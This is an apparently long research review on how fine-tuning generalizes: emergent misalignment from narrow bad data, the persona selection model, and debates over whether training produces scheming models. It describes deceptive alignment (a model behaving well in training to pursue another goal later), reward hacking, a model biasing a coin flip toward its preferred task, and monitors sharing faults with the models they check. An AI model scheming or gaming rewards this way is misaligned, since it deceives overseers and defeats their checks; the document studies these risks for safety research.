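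Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with a learning rate that fell smoothly in some runs and restarted or cycled up and down in others. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better and was also better aligned on other questions. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions on harmful subjects, it shrank to 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness, so most of the apparent advantage came from the small test.

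Training loss predicted alignment well on the larger test (r = 0.84), and runs that fit the financial advice better gave worse answers elsewhere. The schedule seems to have affected how much the model learned, but not which rule it learned. The search covered only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the pipeline, and the researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same low-error region. Their result shows that the narrow solution is hard to find by changing the schedule, but doesn't show that it is rare among all the weights that fit the training data.

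A larger study found similar regularity across different models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and several other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models lay close to one line:

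Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how quickly the behavior spreads to the new subject as the model learns it on the old one. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variance in each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. Changing most settings moved a model along the line without changing the line, so developers could reduce the spread of the behavior mainly by teaching the model less of it.

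The fitted line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. There were also exceptions, such as when models trained on sports advice answered medical questions. The OLMo model had a slope of 0.16 there, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

The slope did change when the researchers updated only three neighboring layers. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home-repair questions, it was 0.63 when they updated the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, both lines would predict unsafe home-repair answers 16% of the time for a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time. At a medical rate of 97.7%, they would predict 60% for the early layers and 40% for the late ones. The real lines also differ in α, but Mukherjee and colleagues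 confirm that late-layer training spreads unsafe advice less at the same medical rate, once the model has learned the behavior well.

This rules out structural failure as the explanation for at least part of the spread. A model can fit the training data about equally well while misbehaving less elsewhere, and restricting which layers training updates makes that outcome easier to reach. The usual tendency to learn the broader solution is therefore an inductive bias that developers can alter. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers updated.

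Contrary data can also overcome the preference. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixed dataset to cause emergent misalignment. A small amount of later training on harmless examples also reduced the misalignment considerably, even when the examples were of a narrow task in a different subject.

The order in which differences appeared in the five-seed experiment fits less well with the idea that the broad rule is simply easier to learn. Models trained on insecure code already differed from those trained on secure code on coding tasks before step 40, but their answers to general questions diverged only after about that point. If models learn easier solutions first, broad misbehavior might have appeared at least as early as the coding habit. This is only weak evidence, because the tests may differ in sensitivity.

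### Predictions from before the fine-tuning

A developer can use the line of Mukherjee and colleagues only after fine-tuning a model and measuring its behavior on the training subject. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict some of the results before the harmful fine-tuning. They recorded a model's internal activity, or activations, as it processed each test question, and used a regression on these activations to predict which questions would receive the worst answers afterwards. The regression had an R² of 20% to 50% on questions left out of the fit. Activations from the pretrained model and from its instruction-following version were both informative.

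The regression learns from the scores of an already fine-tuned model. It predicts differences between questions, but not whether training will produce the narrow or the broad rule. Another result helps explain why fine-tuning affects some questions more than others. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

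A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) showing that a shift toward such a direction can predict how a model's behavior will change. Training data can cause this shift, and so can instructions or examples in a prompt. Developers can therefore measure something other than the behavior they want to explain, but they need to know which traits to look for.

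There is some evidence that different narrow datasets push models toward the same answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases, respectively. The study also measured how training changed each model's preference between fixed pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. On a validation set, all three models shifted toward the misaligned answer in nine of ten pairs, and by almost the same average amount. The medical model wrote all the misaligned answers, so the financial and sports models shifted toward answers that another model wrote. However, ten pairs is a small sample, and a general drop in resistance to harmful text might produce the same result.

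Domingues and colleagues found more variety when they measured behaviors separately. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, the median largest difference in any one behavior was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 from resampling the test items for a single model. Two models can therefore be equally misaligned overall while one is more deceptive and the other more discriminatory. "The broad rule" is really several related rules, and predicting that a model will generalize broadly doesn't specify which one it will learn.

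### Characters learned in pretraining

A model pretrained on human writing has to predict what many kinds of people would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, uses this fact to explain broad generalization. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training should make the Assistant more like that character.

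A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as evidence about who is speaking. The probability of each character h after training is proportional to

(probability of h before training) × (probability that h would give the training answers).

Suppose a model could play one of three characters: a helpful assistant with a starting probability of almost 100%, a generally malicious one with 0.1%, and one that is malicious only in code with 0.001%. The helpful assistant writes insecure code in 2% of its answers, and each of the others does so in 80%. Each insecure answer in the training data therefore multiplies the odds of either malicious character against the helpful one by 40. After three examples, the generally malicious character is about 64 times as likely as the helpful one. It remains 100 times as likely as the character that is malicious only in code, however many examples follow,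 because both are equally likely to give the training answers.

The fine-tuning data fit both the narrow and the broad rule, so which one the model learns depends on how probable each was before fine-tuning. The calculation has the same form as in the volume theory, but it starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights. It also explains why the model doesn't learn the broad rule when the training prompts ask for insecure code. A helpful assistant would write flawed code on request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Researchers use this method, called inoculation prompting, to limit what a model learns from bad examples.

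Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then answered that the United States has 38 states. Rules that fit the training data include "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone in the 19th century". The answer about the states fits only the second rule, since the country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889. Researchers call such cases weird generalization. The result isn't malicious, so a tendency specific to harmful behavior can't explain it.

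Wang and colleagues found other evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity became stronger in emergently misaligned versions. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and they could increase or reduce misalignment by strengthening or weakening it. These results support the claim that fine-tuning draws on something the model learned earlier. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had no post-training before the fine-tuning. However, they had to test it by putting the questions inside code for a web application, where insecure code is harder to separate from broader misbehavior.

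### Whether "simple" means "close to what the model already represents"

Marks and colleagues connect their model to simplicity bias. They argue that once a network can simulate characters, reusing this ability is a simple way to fit the post-training data, so training probably favors it over building a new mechanism for choosing actions. A solution is simple here if it needs little beyond what the network already contains. They compare this reuse with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

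This sense of simplicity differs from some earlier measures, but it fits the compression rule of Marty and colleagues, in which pretraining reduces the number of bits a solution requires. Describing a 19th-century naturalist character from scratch would take a huge number of bits. If the pretrained model already represents that character, selecting it may take only a few, while a rule confined to bird names would need an extra condition. Simplicity here therefore depends on the pretraining data as well as on the choice of measure.

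Like any measure of simplicity, closeness explains a result only if researchers can measure it independently. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment that changes closeness directly. The researchers gave a model a prefix, an opening instruction that set up a character such as "Playful Mentor". They first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to respond under this prefix as it would under its default one. They then trained it on a bad behavior under the prefix and measured narrowness, or how far the behavior stayed confined to the trained context.

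Bringing the character closer to the default reduced narrowness in all nine conditions. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 under "Playful Mentor" and from 34.6 to 2.0 under "Competitor". Closeness therefore helps determine how widely a behavior spreads, and researchers can measure closeness before teaching the behavior. The experiment doesn't show that training produces the closest of several solutions. A direct test would measure how far the model is from the narrow and broad solutions before fine-tuning and use the difference to predict which one it learns.

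### Objections to the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' account can predict how a language model will generalize only if researchers can decide in advance which character a training answer suggests. Bad medical advice might come from someone malicious, careless, ignorant or sarcastic, and these characters would behave differently elsewhere. Marks and colleagues also attribute several kinds of behavior that no human character would show, such as a model contradicting itself about simple sums, to an imperfect simulation of the Assistant. They may be right, but an account that can explain both humanlike and unhumanlike behavior is hard to refute.

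Some results don't fit the idea that training works only as evidence about a character. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. It's hard to see why good chemistry answers would suggest a malicious character. Perhaps any further training partly overwrites the model's earlier safety training, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If so, some emergent misalignment happens because the model loses its old character rather than selecting a new one.

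The strict version also has trouble explaining why it matters which layers training changes. The medical advice gives the same evidence about the speaker in every case, yet the unsafe behavior spreads further when training changes the early layers. The strict version also doesn't explain why GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to 80% of the test questions. In the calculation above, thousands of insecure examples would leave almost no chance that the helpful assistant was speaking. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning purely as evidence is somewhat too strong.

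They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior its characters explain. Post-training can create new internal features, although one study they cite put the share of new features below 1%, and features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret. Small models trained on chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide which of two tasks it got. It wrote the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user rather than the Assistant. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into other text, or the underlying network may have acquired preferences of its own.

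Underspecification can also arise within the persona account. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. Both solutions give the same answers in training, so a developer can't tell whether the model has learned to lie just from knowing that training selects characters.

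Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation of emergent misalignment still contested. Besides explanations based on personas, they list some based on the intent or context that the data imply and others based on the training process. These explanations overlap, and researchers have supported each one with different data, models and training methods, so it is hard to choose between them using the existing results.

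### Shared starting points

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, a rank-32 correction has 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. This restriction could itself favor broad changes over a rule with many exceptions. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA and list this as a limitation. Mukherjee and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found that the slopes for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13, so the restriction is unlikely to be the main cause of the spread in that model.

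As with the hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuning runs that share one pretrained model may give similar results only because of an accident in that model's pretraining. For example, the model might happen to represent insecure coding and general malice in similar ways.

Comparing model families partly addresses this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues used Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon models, which come from separate pretraining runs, so an accident in one run can't explain why they lie near the same lines. But their training texts probably overlap heavily, and the agreement could come from how people write about bad advice and bad character. The families also differ in architecture and post-training, so the remaining differences between them don't measure the effect of the seed.

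None of these studies pretrains a frontier model several times and then fine-tunes each resulting model in the same way. Outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but could not repeat their pretraining. The 20% and 50% rates therefore each describe a single pretrained model, and it is unknown whether a second GPT-4o, trained on the same text from a different seed, would have learned the same broad rule from insecure code.

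## Arguments about which goals future training will instill

Future models can't be tested yet, so writers on AI risk infer their goals from general claims about training. Much of the debate concerns deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. During training, such a model acts just like one with the intended goal, so inductive biases determine which of the two a developer gets.

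### High and low path dependence

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) analyzes the problem separately for high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run learns along the way. If it is low, runs converge on much the same solution whatever happens early on. Hubinger cites the hundred BERT models as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence is the comparison of trained and random networks by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, and "grokking", in which a network does badly on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence at the time.

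Suppose a network can learn feature A or feature B early in training. A makes C easier to learn, and B makes D easier to learn, but the network can't have both C and D. Anything that speeds up learning A then changes the final model, and a developer can predict how the model will turn out by inspecting it halfway through training. But if a more efficient feature E later replaces whichever of C and D the network learned, the early features no longer affect the final model, and the halfway inspection doesn't help predict it.

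"Path dependence" covers several properties that may not occur together. Final models could vary between random seeds, respond to small changes in the set-up, or keep structures that formed early in training. Consistency across seeds bears directly only on the first property, though some people take it as evidence that path dependence in general is low. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same outcome, no feasible number of reruns would reveal the alternative, but a simple deliberate change might produce it every time.

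A demonstration with a two-layer network, 500 units wide, makes this plausible. The network learned to separate two classes of points, and ordinary training led it to one boundary. Training it for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, then continuing without the penalty, led to a different boundary that lasted for at least 5,000 steps. ResNet20 likewise kept using a disfavored cue when it started from weights that already relied on it.

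The other side in this exchange accepted that such a change could work but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference among the runs that training would ordinarily produce. The disagreement is partly about terminology. But developers choose penalties, curricula and fine-tuning stages deliberately, rather than drawing them at random from the runs already sampled. So even when results vary little across those runs, developers can't infer much about what their next change to the pipeline will do.

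### Hubinger's case for deception on both views

Hubinger assumes that training will eventually be so demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. He also assumes that the model will learn it is being trained. He then compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly.

| Kind of model | What training has to build if path dependence is high | What its goal has to specify if path dependence is low |
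|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned: has the intended goal built in | Perfect proxies, before the model learns about its training | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned: aims at whatever it understands the developers to want | An accurate pointer to that understanding | The pointer |
| Deceptively aligned: has another goal and plays along | Long-term versions of the proxies it already has | Any long-term goal |

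In the high case, the model starts with rough proxies, and training improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world. Refining a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, so Hubinger expects the model to understand its training before its proxies are perfect. At that point, the model knows things about what the developers want that it doesn't yet act on, and training can improve its performance by connecting that knowledge to its behavior.

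A pointer to the training objective would make a model pursue that objective, but the pointer may need many corrections. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Training could instead make the model's existing proxy goals long-term. A model that cares about gold coins only in the current episode gains nothing by pretending to share the training objective, while a model that cares about gold coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards until it can get coins freely. Hubinger considers this a small change that improves performance greatly and immediately. Afterwards the model's goal hardly affects its performance, so training no longer corrects it.

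In the low case he treats a model's complexity as a sum:

complexity = world model + planning procedure + goal.

The first two terms should be about equal for all three kinds, so the model with the simplest goal has the advantage. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. But it needs extra reasoning each time it acts, so a bias toward fast computation would disfavor it. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a bias. In one set of translation models, the smallest that could fit the training data had the worst test performance, which he takes as a sign that favoring fast computation would make models generalize badly.

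Robert Kirk, replying to Hubinger's talk, questions whether extending a goal in time is a small change, because the model's planning and its picture of the world must also handle the long term. He also doubts that a model would come to understand much more than it acts on. A model probably learns about the training objective because acting on that knowledge helps, in which case its goals would improve along with its understanding. And a deceptive model also needs a representation of the training objective, or it couldn't plan to satisfy it. An aligned model could use that same representation as its goal. This last objection seems the most damaging to the argument from simplicity, because it leaves only the difference in complexity between two pointers into the same world model.

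David Johnston asked in the same discussion whether the assumptions of the high case produce path dependence at all. Hubinger describes one path that gradient descent should usually take because it is the steepest. If he is right, most runs will end in deception, and they would share that outcome because of the order in which models learn. Hubinger doesn't claim in either branch of his argument that the random seed determines the outcome, so low variation across runs wouldn't be evidence against either branch.

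Hubinger gave rough estimates, which he asked readers not to take too seriously. He put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% if they keep scaling up language modeling. The second figure is lower partly because "predict the text" is a simple goal, which training might instill before the model understands its situation. Developers now do extensive reinforcement learning on top of pretrained language models, so neither scenario quite matches current practice. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found Hubinger's 60% estimate for a catastrophe from deceptive alignment "quite implausible" and put the total risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20%.

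### How much simpler a schemer's goal would be

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a discussion between two researchers, applies the volume argument to goals. In a space of three parameters, the settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter and a line if it fixes two, so training is more likely to find the simpler goal. In the coin game, training should therefore favor "go to the end of the level" over "pick up the coin and go to the end". The researchers proposed testing the idea with a few hundred training runs but didn't run them. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the size of the region each solution occupies.

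In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer report on scheming, Carlsmith considers two definitions of simplicity, the length of a program that reproduces the network's algorithm and the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. Carlsmith mostly uses the parameter count and avoids the circular sense in which a goal is simple merely because training is likely to produce it.

How much simpler a schemer's goal is than the intended goal depends on what developers want the model to do. The intended goal may be complex if they want it to act on human values in general, but a schemer's goal may be no simpler if they only want it to collect gold coins in the current episode.

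Carlsmith estimates the most capacity a model could save by not representing a concept like honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 such concepts, each takes up to about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer can't leave honesty out, because it has to understand honesty to pass as honest. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra parameters a model needs to pursue a concept it already represents. Someone who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things, may need no more brain capacity to pursue the second than the first, although the second is harder to explain.

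If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label can identify any of them, so specifying the intended goal should take at most about 50 bits more than specifying the simplest one. At one parameter per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the difference may be very small. A schemer's extra reasoning might also take up parameters, which could easily offset the parameters saved by having a simpler goal.

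A goal that saves only a few parameters could still be much more likely, though. If training selected solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space, and each extra bit of complexity halved that volume, a goal 50 bits simpler would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Hubinger similarly asks how many bits of advantage deception has. He suggests that something as modest as an ensemble might overcome ten bits, while overcoming ten thousand might require developers to rebuild the training process. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects in proportion to simplicity, and the evidence that it selects by volume comes mostly from small networks. Without knowing how bits of complexity translate into odds, nobody can say whether a 50-bit saving would have a negligible or decisive effect.

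A strong preference for simple goals also implies, oddly, that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, models trained entirely on tasks about gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and most stories about scheming involve a goal with some connection to the training tasks. One could reply that training makes relevant concepts simpler to pursue, but this would also favor the intended goal and the reward, which are among the most relevant concepts.

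Carlsmith also sees a tension with Hubinger's claim that a deceptive model's goal stops changing. If training keeps making goals simpler, a would-be schemer can't protect its current goal by behaving as training rewards, so it has less reason to scheme.

### Counting goals

A related argument is that training will probably produce a schemer simply because many goals could motivate a model to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well honestly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to generalize.

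One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the examples would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Yet trained networks generalize, even though solutions that fail to generalize exist. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in weight space, to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

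Belrose and Pope say both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing is known to favor one. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied that the essay makes a subtle but basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. Counting settings of the weights instead of functions predicts generalization, as in the volume theory, and a counting argument for scheming could also count weight settings. This answers the charge that all counting arguments are absurd, but nobody understands the space of weights well enough to measure how much of it produces schemers. Belrose also doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure of simplicity for neural networks. The experiments with seven-input functions do support compressed size as a rough guide, though only for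 tiny networks.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that fits its training data and outputs a constant everywhere else sounds simpler than one that generalizes. This parody is weaker than their parody of the counting argument, because such a network would need to distinguish the training examples from all other inputs, which makes it complicated.

They also offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it detects a chance to escape. But a single goal can call for very different actions in different situations, and it's unclear whether a bias observed in simple functions would rule out such sharp changes.

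The two sides disagree more clearly about the coin game. A few levels with randomly placed coins largely corrected the agents' goal, even though countless strange goals would also have fit those levels. This is evidence that training doesn't pick evenly among the goals that fit. A reply to the essay argues that these agents couldn't scheme. For a model that can, every long-term goal fits every training example, because the best way to reach the goal is to give the right answers until training ends. Contrary examples can therefore rule out an ordinary proxy, but not the goal of a model that is deliberately giving the right answers. So the coin results are good evidence about agents that don't know they are in training, but much weaker evidence about models that do.

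Belrose and Pope also doubt that models will have goals in the required sense. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that, with enough proposals to choose from, the system would pick plans that exploit the classifier's blind spots, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital. They treat "goal" as a label for patterns in behavior. A developer still has to predict which pattern will continue in a new situation, which Belrose and Pope acknowledge is an open question.

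*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares counting arguments about goals to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. "Random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the essay argues that the same is true of a random goal.

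A critic answered that friendly goals would make up a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals, unless someone built very specific information into that space. The reply was that most DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably give it no legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. The essayist still accepts that counting provides some evidence.

### Selection by behavior

The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, focuses on which patterns of reasoning lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns. A pattern that earns high reward grows stronger and is more likely to influence the finished model.

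At least three kinds of motivation can produce the same best-scoring behavior in training. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it. A schemer wants reward so that it stays in use and can gain power later. A "kludge" has a mix of habits that work on the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

Selection by reward can favor one motivation over another only if they earn different amounts of reward. Suppose one pattern drives 0.1% of a model's behavior and a rival drives the rest. If the first pattern earns more reward, so that each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1, it will overtake the rival after 73 rounds. If the two earn the same reward, the odds never change and the first pattern stays at 0.1%. The outcome among equally rewarded motivations therefore depends on how likely each was beforehand.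 That prior could come from simplicity, from the order of learning, or from the characters a model learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model proposes.

One simplified simulation assumes that reward-seeking helps in many training environments, while other skills transfer poorly between them. Reward-seeking won out over the other skills once the environments were varied enough, and the rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took. Because reward-seeking's usefulness and better transfer are assumptions, the simulation shows what to measure in real models but not that reward-seeking will win out in them.

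According to a later clarification of the model, the three motivations could lead to radically different behavior after training. An AI system that cheats on tests out of habit may do nothing worse in a new setting, while a capable reward-seeker might look for new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. The clarification also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. An AI system might change its motivations by thinking about them or by exchanging ideas with other systems, much as culture strongly shapes human motives. In that case, selection in training wouldn't predict the result.

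### Forecasts and audits

If a model's goal depends largely on the random seed, forecasts should give probabilities, such as a one-in-five chance that a training run produces a model that schemes. Auditing one model then provides little evidence about others trained the same way with different seeds, so each needs its own audit. Repeated small-scale runs can estimate the rate of scheming if that rate carries over to larger models, but they can't identify which large run will go wrong.

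If a preference shared across training runs determines which proxy a model adopts, a few small runs may reveal it. Such runs are most informative about ordinary proxies, because a model too weak to understand its training can't show whether a stronger one would scheme. Even with a shared preference, rare exceptions are possible, like the outliers among the 512 maze agents.

The same audit result means different things in the two cases. Suppose an audit passes every good model and misses 10% of bad ones. If 20% of runs are bad, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being bad. If 95% are bad, the chance is 66%. A developer who retrains with new seeds until a model passes faces the same odds, and would do better to change the pipeline if 95% of runs are bad. A 10% miss rate is also optimistic for schemers, which would be trying to pass. Hubinger expects that training a model on the situations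 in which it was caught would mostly make it more cautious about when to defect.

Models would also be more likely to fail together if their bad goals had a common cause. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of a bad goal. If the chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one model has a bad goal and a 0.1% chance that all three do. If one unknown bias in a shared training pipeline determines the outcome for all three, there is a 10% chance that all three have bad goals. This matters when a developer uses one model to monitor another, because a monitor from the same pipeline might share the fault it is supposed to catch.

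An advantage of high path dependence is that checks and corrections made midway through training are more likely to hold for the final model, whereas with low path dependence a late reorganization could undo them. The drawback is that a laboratory copying another's safe procedure may have to copy it very exactly.

### Human evolution as a single run

Writers on AI risk often compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that want many other things. Belrose and Pope discuss an older version of the puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, because in a pond the dots are nearly always flies. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there needn't be an exact fact about what the frog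 is aiming at, and that selection only has to produce the right behavior in situations frogs are likely to meet. That is enough for a frog that stays in its pond, but predicting what it would do in a room full of drifting black specks still requires knowing which cue it uses.

Human tastes show that selection can produce proxies, but not how often the same proxies would appear if evolution started again. Sweetness was a useful sign of energy-rich food, and people still seek it in drinks that contain no sugar. The billions of people alive today don't count as separate runs of evolution, because they share nearly all of their evolutionary history, just as the hundred fine-tuned BERTs shared one pretraining run.

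An easily detected cue such as sweetness seems a good candidate to recur if evolution were rerun. The tongue can detect sugar within seconds, while a meal's effect on the number of one's grandchildren takes decades to appear. An attachment to a particular ritual or style of music looks much more like an accident of history. Carlsmith notes that human goals have an intelligible connection to reproductive fitness, which fits poorly with the idea that selection finds the simplest possible goal regardless of what mattered for fitness along the way. He adds that evolution is plausibly path-dependent. The volume bound might also apply to evolution, since it concerns maps from inputs to outputs in general, but a bias toward simple bodies or molecules wouldn't necessarily be a bias toward simple motives.

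Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale. In Richard Lenski's experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from one ancestor, have evolved separately under the same conditions. All twelve came to grow faster in their flasks than the ancestor, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Someone who had seen only that population might have thought citrate feeding was the normal result. For human tastes, the closest substitute for a rerun is to compare distantly related animals that came to depend on similar food. If a liking for sweetness arose separately in many of them, that would be much better evidence of a shared preference than its presence in every human.
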